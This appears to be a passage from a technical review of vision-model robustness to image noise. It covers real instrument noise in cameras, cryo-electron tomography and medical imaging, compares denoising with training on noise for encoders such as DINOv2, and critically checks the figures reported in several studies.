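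If the model fails on the new noise, the tester can fine-tune a copy on it, as Li and colleagues did with their distortions. A large improvement shows that the images still contain information that the original model could not use. If the fine-tuned copy also fails, the noise may have destroyed too much of the information in the images.

The next test varies the noise level and keeps the original noise type. It should include milder noise as well as stronger noise, because a network can adapt to the strengths it has trained on. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) draws sigma at random during training because networks can memorise fixed strengths and then do poorly in other noise.

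The tester adds the noise before resizing instead of after, or saves the noisy images as JPEG files, since resizing and JPEG compression can both change the noise that reaches the model.

The last step is to choose new photographs of the same categories, ideally taken after the training data was collected. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 3.1 percent of one sketch test set among the web images used for training. The tester must measure clean accuracy again on the new set, because accuracy may drop for reasons unrelated to noise.

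In an invented example, a developer has fine-tuned an encoder on Gaussian noise and claims that it is robust to noise. The tester uses 1,000 photographs in 16 categories to compare it with the version before fine-tuning. The original test adds Gaussian noise at −3 dB after resizing.

| Setting changed | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 40 points | – |
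| Noise type: cloud-like, −3 dB | 30% | 34% | 4 points | 10% |
| Level: Gaussian, −8 dB | 15% | 45% | 30 points | 75% |
| Order: noise before resizing | 84% | 88% | 4 points | 10% |
| Image set: new photographs | 38% | 74% | 36 points | 90% |

The two 4-point gains mean different things. With cloud-like noise, both versions do badly, so the fine-tuning hardly helped. Suppose it corrected 120 answers and spoiled 80. The standard error of the gain is then 1.4 points, so the improvement is probably real but small. With noise added before resizing, both versions do well because resizing averages much of the noise away, so there was little left to improve.

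The results support the narrower claim that fine-tuning greatly improves recognition in independent Gaussian noise at −3 and −8 dB, on photographs of these 16 categories, when the noise reaches the encoder at full strength. The tester has not yet combined two changes, such as cloud-like noise at −8 dB. If the intended use combines several changes, as images from real instruments usually do, that combination needs its own test.

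## Testing on images from real low-signal instruments

Tests of vision models on noise usually start from a clear photograph and add computer-generated noise. Images from a camera in near darkness, an electron microscope or a low-dose CT scanner are already noisy, and often no clear version exists. Researchers who use these instruments often simulate their test images too, because they then know the correct answers and the exact noise level. A test on "cryo-electron" or "medical" images may therefore also use artificial noise.

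### How real noise differs

Gaussian noise with a fixed sigma is equally strong in every part of a picture. Camera noise depends on brightness. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average and its circuits add read noise with a standard deviation of σ<sub>r</sub> electrons, the variance of the noise is

$$N+\sigma_r^2.$$

Bright areas therefore have more noise than dark ones, and a single sigma cannot reproduce both.

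Real noise is also correlated between pixels. In most colour cameras, each pixel records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two values from neighbouring pixels, which spreads one pixel's error to others. Denoising, sharpening and compression spread it further. CT and MRI scanners compute each pixel from many measurements, so an error in one measurement can appear as a streak or texture across the image.

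Dim scenes often need long exposures, which add motion blur. The blur happens before the sensor adds its noise, so a simulation must also blur the image first, or the blurring would smooth the noise away. Sensors also have fixed patterns, because some pixels are slightly more sensitive than others or give a signal even in the dark. Averaging many exposures reduces the random noise but not these patterns.

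Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Contrastive Pre-trained Foundation Model for Deciphering Imaging Noisomics across Modalities* that a mixture of Poisson and Gaussian noise no longer describes the noise in modern cameras, because processing adds artefacts. They trained a network to estimate five components of an image's noise: Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper, quantisation (rounding to a limited number of brightness levels) and anisotropic (directional). The network learned to give similar embeddings to different pictures with the same noise, and different embeddings to the same picture with different noise.

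In smartphone photographs, the estimated Gaussian, Poisson and quantisation noise rose with the camera's sensitivity setting, as expected from physics. Anisotropic noise depended mostly on shutter speed and brightness. In microscope images from deep inside a mouse brain, raising the laser power with depth lowered the anisotropic component from 9.6 to 6.2 percent but raised the Poisson component from 1.7 to 3.5 percent, so the mixture can change even with the same instrument and specimen. The network was trained on synthetic noise and can only represent real noise as a mixture of its five components.

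### Photon-counting cameras

Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, classified pictures taken with about one photon per pixel. A quanta image sensor is made of tiny cells that can each detect a single photon. Its read noise was about 0.25 electrons, compared with 2 or more in a conventional sensor. At one photon per pixel, the read noise of a conventional sensor is larger than the signal.

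Their simulation multiplies the scene by a gain, applies the colour filter, draws a Poisson count for each pixel, adds read noise, and rounds and clips the result to a whole number from 0 to 31. It also includes dark current and differences in sensitivity between pixels. The contrast SNR of such an image depends on the photon count and the read noise. For a picture with an average of 0.5 and a contrast of 0.27, the contrast is 54 percent of the average, so

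$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{(0.54N)^2}{N+\sigma_r^2}.$$

The table gives the results before rounding and clipping, leaving out dark current and sensitivity differences.

| Photons per pixel | Quanta sensor, 0.25 electrons | Conventional sensor, 2 electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 dB | −2.3 dB |
| 1 | −5.6 dB | −12.3 dB |
| 0.25 | −12.3 dB | −23.7 dB |

The better sensor gains nearly 7 dB at one photon per pixel. Anyone testing a model in low light must therefore report the read noise as well as the amount of light.

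The classifier came from student-teacher learning. The teacher is a network trained on clean pictures, and its weights stay fixed. The student receives the noisy version of each picture and learns both to name the object and to produce the same internal features as the teacher does for the clean version. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_j\frac{1}{n_j}\left\|\hat\phi_j(x_{\text{clean}})-\phi_j(x_{\text{noisy}})\right\|^2,$$

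where the first term penalises wrong categories, φ̂<sub>*j*</sub> and φ<sub>*j*</sub> are the *n*<sub>*j*</sub> features in layer *j* of the teacher and the student, and λ sets the balance. After training, only the student is needed.

Gnanasambandam and Chan compared the student-teacher method with a denoiser followed by a classifier, a denoiser and classifier trained together, and a denoiser trained to suit a fixed classifier. All the methods used VGG-16 as the classifier. In simulations with 0.25 to 4 photons per pixel, the student-teacher method was consistently the most accurate. These simulations used ten dog breeds and only 479 test pictures, so the standard error of an accuracy can reach 2.3 points, and small differences between methods mean little.

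They also tested images from real cameras and report successful classification at one photon per pixel or fewer. They displayed pictures on a screen and photographed them from a metre away with a prototype quanta camera and a commercial camera. This gives real sensor noise and a known correct answer for every image, although a picture on a screen has less depth and a smaller range of brightness than a real scene.

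In *Ultra-low-light computer vision using trained photon correlations*, Sohoni, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) changed the light source as well as the classifier. A laser and a crystal produced pairs of photons with related positions, so detecting one photon narrowed down where its partner should arrive. False counts from the camera or background light have no such partners. A network learned to use the pairs to recognise simple shapes from a set of at most 100 separate exposures, each with up to 200 photons. The researchers trained the pattern of the light together with the network.

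The same kind of network was less accurate with ordinary light, by up to 15 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and up to 18 according to its introduction. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower using light with untrained pairs than using light with trained ones. Sohoni and colleagues estimate that their method needs between a sixth and a half as much light. The method works only where the user controls the illumination, so it would not help with a night photograph or a telescope image.

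Both results come from networks trained for a few categories and a particular instrument. They show that very few photons can be enough for recognition, but they don't show that CLIP, DINOv2 or a VLM could recognise the same images. The 2020 study predates all three.

### Cryo-electron tomography

Cryo-electron tomography makes three-dimensional images of molecules, including molecules inside frozen cells. The electron beam breaks chemical bonds in the specimen and gradually destroys its fine detail, so the total dose must stay low and be split among many images taken at different angles. Tilting the specimen from −60 to +60 degrees in steps of 2 degrees takes 61 images. By the rule for counting noise, each has an SNR about 18 dB lower than a single image taken with the whole dose.

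Software combines the tilted images into a volume, and researchers cut out a small cube, called a subtomogram, around each molecule. The specimen cannot tilt all the way round, so the data from some directions are missing. *Towards Foundation Models for Cryo-ET Subtomogram Analysis* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual SNR of subtomograms as 0.01 to 0.1, or −20 to −10 dB, which is a contrast SNR calculated over a volume.

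They trained an encoder on 904,000 simulated subtomograms of 452 structures, all versions of two molecular machines, the proteasome and part of the ribosome. Training pulled the embedding of each noisy cube towards that of its clean version and away from that of an extremely noisy one. They added independent Gaussian noise to the finished cubes to set the SNR exactly. Real noise enters the tilted images, and the reconstruction then makes it correlated. The training cubes also came from a full range of angles, so they had no missing directions.

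The classification test used an older set of simulated cubes with five molecules, so chance accuracy is 20 percent. The encoder had not been trained on these exact structures, but two of them, a ribosome and a proteasome, are closely related to molecules in its training set. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a three-layer classifier, or head, on nearly clean cubes plus a tenth of the noisy ones. The table compares this classifier with a linear probe on the same encoder and with two encoders trained on ordinary pictures. One of these, MAE, learned to fill in hidden patches, and its row shows results after the whole network was trained further on cubes.

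| Encoder and classifier | −10 dB | −13 dB | −15 dB | −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder, three-layer head | 67.4% | 53.1% | 40.1% | 27.5% |
| New encoder, linear probe | 48.3% | 36.9% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| MAE, whole network trained further | 67.1% | 46.2% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| DINOv2, frozen, three-layer head | 32.4% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 21.2% |

At −20 dB, the best result is only 7.5 points above chance, and the classifier did not recognise any examples of one of the five molecules. The accuracies in the top row are also somewhat uncertain. The classes are equally large, so each accuracy should equal the average recall across the five molecules, where recall is the share of a molecule's cubes that the model classified correctly. These averages are 66.1, 50.8, 44.3 and 27.5 percent, and the first three differ from the corresponding accuracies by one to four points.

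Jiang and colleagues argue that the encoder succeeds because of its embeddings, not the classifier. The linear probe results only partly support this. At −10 dB, the probe scores 28 points above chance, compared with 47 for the three-layer head. At −20 dB, the head is only slightly above chance, and the probe's margin is a third as large. The probe takes a weighted sum of the embeddings, which misses much of their information, so using it alone would make this encoder look considerably worse in noise than it is.

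At −10 dB, the fully trained MAE does as well as the specialised encoder, but the specialised encoder leads by 7 points at −13 dB and 10 points at −15 dB. The part of its training that contrasts clean and extremely noisy cubes does not explain this lead. When the researchers removed it, accuracy fell by 4 points at −10 dB but changed by less than 2 points at the other levels, rising slightly at the two lowest.

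DINOv2's poor result probably has causes besides noise. It was trained on flat photographs, and its recall averaged only about 70 percent even on nearly clean cubes, where most of the other encoders exceeded 95 percent. In noise at −10 dB, it recognised 97 percent of the ribosomes but at most 6 percent of each of three other molecules, so it evidently labelled most cubes "ribosome". One of Geirhos's networks defaulted to "bottle" in the same way.

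Results on clean images were again a poor predictor of results on noisy ones. Average recall fell from 98 percent on nearly clean cubes to 27 percent at −10 dB for a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, and from 99 to 51 percent for a Swin transformer, which processes patches in local windows. The nearly clean figures may be too high because the models' heads were trained on those cubes.

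Real data appear only in a separate test of averaging. The model aligned between 400 and 3,120 real cubes of the same molecule, and software averaged them into a clearer one. If the noise is independent, averaging that many copies raises the SNR by 26 to 35 dB, so a clear average does not show that the model could identify a single cube. The reported resolutions are also too fine for the data's voxels (three-dimensional pixels), because a volume cannot show detail finer than two voxels. The ribosome data have voxels of 1.365 nanometres, so the limit is 2.73 nanometres, but Jiang and colleagues report 1.21. Their values for the other three molecules are also below the limit. These figures cannot be correct unless the final averages used smaller voxels.

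### Medical images: MedQ-Deg

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 VLMs on medical questions with degraded images. The benchmark has 24,894 question-answer pairs covering seven kinds of imaging: MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin imaging and tissue microscopy. Nine of the models are commercial, 21 are open general models and 10 are specialised in medicine.

The 18 degradations fall into five groups:

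- noise: Gaussian noise and low-dose CT
- artefacts: CT scans with too few or too narrow a range of angles, MRI scans with missing measurements, uneven brightness or ghost images, and blood cells or dark spots on microscope slides
- resolution and blur: low resolution, motion blur, Gaussian blur and air bubbles on slides
- intensity: changes in brightness, exposure and contrast
- motion: rotation and shifts of the image

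All the noise is simulated, but some of it follows the physics of the instrument. For low-dose CT, the program adds Poisson noise to the scanner's raw measurements before they are reconstructed into an image, so the noise in the image is correlated much as it is in a real scan.

Three radiologists set the levels. L0 is the original image. At L1, the features needed for a diagnosis are still intact, and at L2, diagnosis is difficult but possible. The radiologists then removed about 8 percent of the image-question pairs, including those in which the damage hid the answer and those that a person could answer without the image. These are some of the results:

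| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | Drop from L1 to L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% | 3.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 66.5% | 62.0% | 4.5 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% | 6.5 points |

Accuracy changes little between L0 and L1 but clearly falls between L1 and L2. Liu and colleagues call this a "cliff effect" and describe a catastrophic collapse, which is too strong for a drop of about 4 to 6 points. The shape of the curve is also uncertain because the levels have no common physical scale. The radiologists defined L1 so that the important features would survive, so a small first drop is expected. Finding a cliff would require testing more levels, including some beyond L2.

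A 5-point drop could still be a large share of the accuracy the images contribute, but we can't calculate that share without a no-image baseline. The radiologists' check does not replace this baseline, because a model may guess from patterns in the wording that a person would not notice. Low starting accuracy can also hide damage. Questions about treatment had the smallest average drop, but the open general models got only 10.5 percent of them right, so they had little accuracy to lose.

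Averaged over all models and both levels, artefacts lowered accuracy by 5.4 points and motion by 4.6, compared with 3.2 for noise, 3.0 for blur and low resolution, and 2.0 for intensity. The comparison is fairer than most because the radiologists set every degradation by the same standard. Testing a medical model only with added noise would therefore probably miss the more harmful problems. However, the groups cover different kinds of images, since most artefacts apply only to CT, MRI or microscope slides.

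### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

To measure confidence in MedQ-Deg, the researchers asked each question ten times and checked how consistent the answers were. With *K* options and a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of answers for option *i*, the confidence is

$$C=1+\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i.$$

It is 1 if all ten answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. The calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy. It was positive for all models and grew from L0 to L2. Confidence therefore fell by less than accuracy, if it fell at all, as in Fauzan and Surya's fog test.

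The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because *C* is not the probability that an answer is right. If a model chooses A seven times and B three times on a four-option question, *C* is 0.56. If the model's answers to such questions are right 70 percent of the time, the shift would be −14 points and the model would appear underconfident, even though the share of its most common answer matches its accuracy. A model that gives the same answer every time because of the question's wording has a *C* of 1, even if it doesn't use the image.

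Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models are more overconfident, and compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. Part of the pattern follows from the formula, because if two models are equally consistent, the less accurate one must have the larger shift. AUROC would show whether a model is more consistent when it is right than when it is wrong.

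### Artefacts in brain scans, eye scans and chest X-rays

*Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both images they should interpret and images they should reject. It used 200 brain MRI scans, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing disease. Each image also had ten altered versions, made by applying noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation at a weak or strong level. The weakly altered images were still readable, but the strongly altered ones were unusable, and the correct response was to say so.

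Accuracy on the original images was only around 60 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Weak noise on chest X-rays reduced one of the better models to 46.6 percent, a loss of nearly 40 percent of its clean accuracy. With 200 images, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. Some changes helped, such as weak cropping, which raised accuracy on brain scans by more than 10 points for some models, perhaps because it removed irrelevant areas and left the tumour near the centre.

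Models usually flagged only 10 to 20 percent of the unusable images, but the rate depended heavily on the artefact and the prompt. One model recognised more than 80 percent of the brain scans with strong motion as unusable. In another case, changing the prompt raised the rate for images with strong noise from almost zero to over 60 percent. More caution can also reduce accuracy on readable images. Prompting one model to reason step by step lowered its detection of disease in slightly blurred chest X-rays from about 81 to 33 percent, largely because Cheng and colleagues counted refusals and unclear answers as errors.

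### Comparing artificial and real noise

The noise levels in these studies are not on one scale. The table uses a picture with a contrast of 0.27 for the photographs.

| Test | Definition of the level | Contrast SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a sigma of 255 | Variance of picture over variance of noise, after clipping | −12.4 dB |
| Gnanasambandam and Chan, simulated quanta sensor | Average photons per pixel | 0.6 to −12.3 dB |
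| Jiang and colleagues | Variance of signal over variance of noise in a cube | −10 to −20 dB |
| Liu and colleagues | Radiologists' judgement | unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues | Weak or strong | unknown |

Even the figures in decibels are not fully comparable, because the SNR of a subtomogram depends on how much empty space surrounds the molecule. If the molecule fills only a small part of the cube, doubling the cube's sides makes its volume eight times as large and lowers the variance of the signal, and so the SNR, by about 9 dB, without changing how the molecule looks.

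Medical SNRs often need another conversion because many radiologists divide the average brightness of a tissue by the standard deviation of the noise. A scan with an SNR of 10 by this definition has a brightness SNR of 20 dB. But a lesion 5 percent brighter than its surroundings differs from them by only half the standard deviation of the noise, or −6 dB. Whether a model can detect the lesion depends on its size and on how much averaging can reduce the noise.

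A direct comparison would use real and artificial noise on the same pictures. The tester can photograph pictures on a screen, as Gnanasambandam and Chan did, taking many short exposures of each one. The average of these exposures is the clean reference, and the differences between them show how the noise varies with brightness and between neighbouring pixels. A fixed pattern would remain in the average, so the tester must measure it separately, with exposures of a uniform grey field and in complete darkness.

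The model then receives a real exposure, the reference with simulated photon and read noise, and the reference with plain Gaussian noise. All three should have the same contrast SNR at the model's input. If artificial noise is a good substitute, accuracy reaches its midpoint at nearly the same SNR in all three, the same models do best, and the errors are mostly on the same images. If only the Gaussian version differs, the noise's dependence on brightness matters. If both artificial versions give better results than the real exposures, the likely causes are correlated noise, fixed patterns or processing, and changing one at a time would show which.

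Liu and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind, using 2,000 questions about real degraded medical images. The models ranked almost the same as on simulated images, with a few neighbours swapping places. This helps in choosing a model, but it does not show that accuracy fell by the same amount on real and simulated images. Models also differ in medical knowledge, which could keep the ranking stable whatever the image quality. Ranking them on clean images would show how much of the agreement comes from this. The researchers also found that simulated and real images had overlapping embeddings in a medical version of CLIP, but this could be because the encoder responds more to the type of scan than to its noise.

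None of these studies compares CLIP, DINOv2 or a general VLM on real and simulated sensor noise at the same measured SNR. For cryo-electron tomography, the missing test is to classify single real molecules of known identity, for example from separately purified samples. In medicine, the closest equivalent would be to ask the same questions about real normal-dose and low-dose scans of the same patient.

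## Judging a remedy: denoising first or training on noise

A user whose vision model fails on noisy images can either clean the images first or train the model on noise. A denoiser leaves the model unchanged but adds a processing step for every image, and it may remove real detail or invent false detail. Training on noise adds no such step, but it can lower accuracy on clean images and may help with only one kind of noise, as in the 2018 tests with uniform and salt-and-pepper noise.

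### What a denoiser can add

A denoiser receives only the noisy image, so it cannot supply new information about the scene. If *c* is the object's category, *y* the noisy image and *d*(*y*) the denoised one, then

$$I(c;\,d(y))\le I(c;\,y),$$

where *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Denoising can still help because a model trained on clear photographs makes better use of an image that resembles one. The denoiser also contributes what it has learned about how pictures usually look. A model trained on enough noisy images could learn the same things itself.

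Denoisers fail in different ways depending on their training. A denoiser trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a digit could be a 3 or an 8, the output is a blurry mix of the two. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, can produce a sharp digit, but it may be the wrong one.

An early example with very strong noise is *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), in which Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. They used noise with a sigma of up to 1.0 on the 0–1 scale. A diffusion model expects a weighted mixture of image and noise, √α·*x* + √(1 − α)·ε, so the noisy image *x* + σε must first be multiplied by √α, with

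$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Diffusion models usually use a brightness scale from −1 to 1, on which this sigma becomes 2.0 and α is 0.2. The model then removes the noise in one step. The aim was a guarantee against adversarial perturbations, and the final answer was a majority vote over many noisy copies of the same clean image. Together, these copies contain far more information than one noisy photograph, so the vote's accuracy is weak evidence of recognition accuracy from a single exposure.

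### How "Ditch the Denoiser" works

Lu and colleagues combine the two routes by using a denoiser during training and discarding it afterwards. Their four-step method needs no clean images.

They begin by training a denoiser called Neighbor2Neighbor on the noisy images. It takes two smaller images from neighbouring pixels of one noisy picture and learns to predict one from the other. Suppose two neighbours have the same clean value *x* and noisy values *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>. If their noise is independent and averages zero, the expected error of a network *f* is

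$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(y_1)-y_2)^2=\mathbb{E}\,(f(y_1)-x)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The last term does not depend on the network, so the best prediction of the noisy neighbour is also the best prediction of the clean value. Clipping breaks the second condition, so at a sigma of 255 the denoiser learns to produce a low-contrast picture. Noise that neighbouring pixels share breaks the first condition, so the denoiser tends to keep it as if it were part of the scene.

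Lu and colleagues next pretrain DINOv2 on the denoised images. In the main experiment, this takes 30 of 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. Training then restarts on the original noisy images for the other 70 epochs, with the learning rate and other schedules reset. They call this order a noise curriculum. They generate the noise once, before training, so each photograph keeps the same noise pattern throughout, as it would in a real collection of noisy images.

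At very high noise levels, they add a frozen teacher, a copy of the network trained on denoised images whose weights no longer change. The student also still learns to match the scores of DINOv2's usual running-average teacher. The scores act as probabilities, and the cross-entropy *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p* log *q* penalises disagreement between them. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=H\big(T(y_a),S(y_b)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}+\lambda\,H\big(T_{\text{dn}}(d(y)_a),S(y_b)\big).$$

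*S* is the student, *T* the running teacher and *T*<sub>dn</sub> the frozen one. The subscripts *a* and *b* mark different crops and other alterations of the image. In each *H*, the scores cover both the whole image and its patches. The middle term keeps embeddings from bunching together, and λ sets the strength of the frozen teacher. The student must match the running teacher's scores for the noisy image and the frozen teacher's scores for the denoised one.

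The frozen teacher must come from the same training run as the student. With a separately trained teacher, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points at a λ of 0.2, and at a λ of 1.1 accuracy was lower than with the curriculum and no frozen teacher. A likely reason is that individual scores have no fixed meaning, so the same score might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another.

### Results on ImageNet

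Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder, using images with the same type and level of noise as the test images. The table shows accuracy on the full ImageNet set.

| Training | Sigma 100 | Sigma 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| Noise curriculum | 70.9% | 53.5% |
| Noise curriculum with frozen teacher | 72.1% | 55.8% |
| Denoised images, with the denoiser kept in use | 73.1% | 57.2% |

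An encoder trained and tested on clean images scored 79.0 percent. Noise at a sigma of 255 lowers the score by 28 points, and the curriculum with the frozen teacher recovers 4.8 of them, or 17 percent. Keeping the denoiser recovers only slightly more, 6.2 points, and both results remain more than 20 points below the clean score.

Another table in the preprint gives 54.9 percent for the frozen-teacher version at a sigma of 255, which would reduce its gain from 4.8 to 3.9 points. *Master's Project Report* (Lu, 2026) includes the conference version of the paper, where both tables give 55.8 percent. With 50,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the two figures probably come from different training runs or probe settings.

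The frozen-teacher version also gets extra training. Its teacher trains on denoised images for 100 epochs, and the student branches off after 30 of these and trains on noisy images for another 70. That makes 170 epochs of DINOv2 training, excluding the denoiser's training, compared with 100 for the encoder trained only on noisy images. The plain curriculum's 2.5-point gain is cleaner evidence because that version stays within 100 epochs, apart from the denoiser's training.

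### How the gain depends on training time

Lu and colleagues tried three training lengths on ImageNet-100, which has 50,000 training images, with noise at a sigma of 255. The frozen teacher needs no extra epochs in this setting.

| Training | 200 epochs | 500 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 35.8% | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Noise curriculum | 47.9% | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| Noise curriculum with frozen teacher | 54.6% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
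| Denoised images, with the denoiser kept in use | 57.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| Frozen teacher's lead over noisy images only | 18.8 points | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |

The lead shrinks mainly because training on noisy images alone improves so much with more epochs. The frozen-teacher version does better after 500 epochs than plain noisy training does after 1,000, so the method saves about half the training. It is unknown whether it would still lead after several thousand epochs. With 5,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the 0.6-point difference between the two curriculum versions at 1,000 epochs is within sampling error.

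The curriculum works almost as well with a barely trained denoiser. With noise at a sigma of 100 and 200 epochs of training, it raised accuracy from 55.4 to 68.1 percent with a fully trained denoiser and to 66.1 percent with one trained for a single epoch. The order of training matters more than the quality of the denoiser, since accuracy fell to 48.0 percent when Lu mixed noisy and denoised images at random. At the same noise level, the curriculum also improved accuracy for five other training methods by 1 to 6 points.

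### Clean images, other noise and the released DINOv2

Training on strong noise lowers accuracy on clean images. On the clean ImageNet test images, the frozen-teacher encoder scored 65.6 percent after training at a sigma of 255 and 75.2 percent after training at 100, compared with 79.0 percent for an encoder trained on clean images. On ImageNet-100, after 1,000 epochs at a sigma of 255, it scored 59.4 percent on clean images, compared with 81.4 percent for an encoder trained on clean images. It scored 59.6 percent on noisy images, so removing all the noise did not help, because clean images differed from those it was trained on.

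In four of five settings, a curriculum encoder did better on clean images than an encoder trained on denoised images and tested without its denoiser. Lu and colleagues conclude that denoising loses useful information. That is plausible, but the second encoder could also have done worse because clean images were unfamiliar to it. Denoised images are smoother than clean photographs and, at a sigma of 255, have less contrast.

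Every noisy test uses the same type of noise the encoder was trained on. Lu and colleagues trained separate encoders for Gaussian, shot and speckle noise, and tested each on its own type. In another experiment, they replaced 2 or 10 percent of the noisy images with clean ones in both the training and test sets, so the two still matched. The results therefore show that an encoder can adapt to a known noise source, but not that it becomes robust to noise in general.

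Lu also tested the released version of DINOv2, the obvious alternative to training a new encoder. It scored 84.5 percent on clean images. At a sigma of 255, it scored 8.9 percent with a probe trained on clean images and 29.0 percent with one trained on noisy images. The frozen-teacher encoder scored 55.8 percent at the same noise level, which shows that the noisy images contain much information that the released encoder loses.

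At a sigma of 100, the released DINOv2 reached 70.3 percent with a probe trained on noisy images, only 1.8 points below the frozen-teacher encoder, and it remained far better on clean images. Its advantages include a much larger training set. Training a new probe may be enough at this noise level. The released DINOv2 still needs to be tested with a denoiser in front and a probe trained on denoised images, which would show whether the encoder needs retraining at all.

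### FastDINOv2: noise in part of the image

Adding noise to only part of each training image can preserve clean accuracy. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pretrained DINOv2 on images shrunk to 112 pixels per side for the first three quarters of the epochs. For the last quarter, they used 224-pixel images with noise only in one random square. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 and on its distorted version, the latter averaged over the five ImageNet-C severity levels. The probes were trained only on clean images.

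| Test images | DINOv2 | FastDINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Impulse noise | 27.0% | 54.6% |
| Shot noise | 31.1% | 55.3% |
| Speckle noise | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| Defocus blur | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| Coarse pixels | 51.8% | 49.2% |

The gain extends to four noise types with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, but the noise in all four is independent from pixel to pixel. These four types account for about 85 percent of the total improvement over 19 distortions, so the gain is mostly robustness to fine-grained noise. In Mintun and colleagues' tests of a similar method, Patch Gaussian, only 13 percent of the gain carried over to new distortions.

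The noisy squares, rather than the small images, improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. Without the squares, accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1 to 29.6 percent. In a separate test with 200 epochs of otherwise ordinary training, the squares alone raised it from 21.7 to 48.7 percent.

On the full ImageNet set, with a larger network, the overall benefit disappeared. FastDINOv2's average error on ImageNet-C was 56.7 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for DINOv2, and its accuracy on clean images was 76.2 percent, compared with 77.8 percent. Either the gain on noisy images became much smaller or losses on other distortions cancelled it, and telling which would require separate results for noise. The method did reduce training from 16.6 to 10.3 GPU-days. Some of that saving may come from fewer epochs, because FastDINOv2 ran for 200 and Zhang and colleagues list the DINOv2 run as 250 in one place and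 200 in another.

### Do vision-language models prefer worse images?

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that VLMs sometimes answer better when their images are degraded. They applied Gaussian noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to images from several question sets, but did not give the noise strength in their main results table.

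The improvements appear mostly on reasoning questions and in older models. With Gaussian noise, LLaVA-1.6 rose from 26.5 to 29.8 percent on MathVista, a set of math questions with images. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 64.85 to 65.59 percent on the image questions of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost about 4 points on both. All three models got worse at reading text in photographs.

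Some of these improvements may be due to chance. The ScienceQA percentages are consistent with a set of 2,017 questions, so LLaVA-1.5 gained a net total of only 15 correct answers. That gain would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than about 56 answers had switched between right and wrong. A no-image baseline would show whether the images contribute enough to these scores for noise to matter.

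Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation helps a model focus on the relevant parts of an image. In LLaVA-1.5, attention became more concentrated as degradation increased. But attention can concentrate on the wrong parts, and the only evidence that it fell on the relevant ones is a single example image. The fog results for two other models, Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, equal their clean results in every subcategory of two question sets, so those tests probably used the clean images by mistake.

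### Restoring images before asking questions

The same study tested image restoration, using different programs for different degradations. For Gaussian noise, it used NAFNet, a conventional network trained on noisy smartphone photographs, and DiffBIR, which uses a diffusion model. The results are clearest on TextVQA, which tests reading text.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | After NAFNet | After DiffBIR |
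|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 63.8% | 59.1% | 58.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.9% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 38.3% |

NAFNet recovered about 30 percent of Qwen's loss but did not help the other two models. DiffBIR, a diffusion model, lowered all three models' scores, Qwen's by 27 points. It may have replaced unclear letters with sharp but wrong ones. Another diffusion program, used on motion blur, also left Qwen at 38.3 percent, so a shared processing step such as shrinking the images may also have contributed.

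Other restoration results look like errors in the test software, so they are not evidence about restoration. Qwen scored 0.00 percent on ScienceQA's image questions after every restoration, which is worse than guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, after conventional restoration of each of the five degradations, and exactly 33.1 percent after diffusion-based restoration of each.

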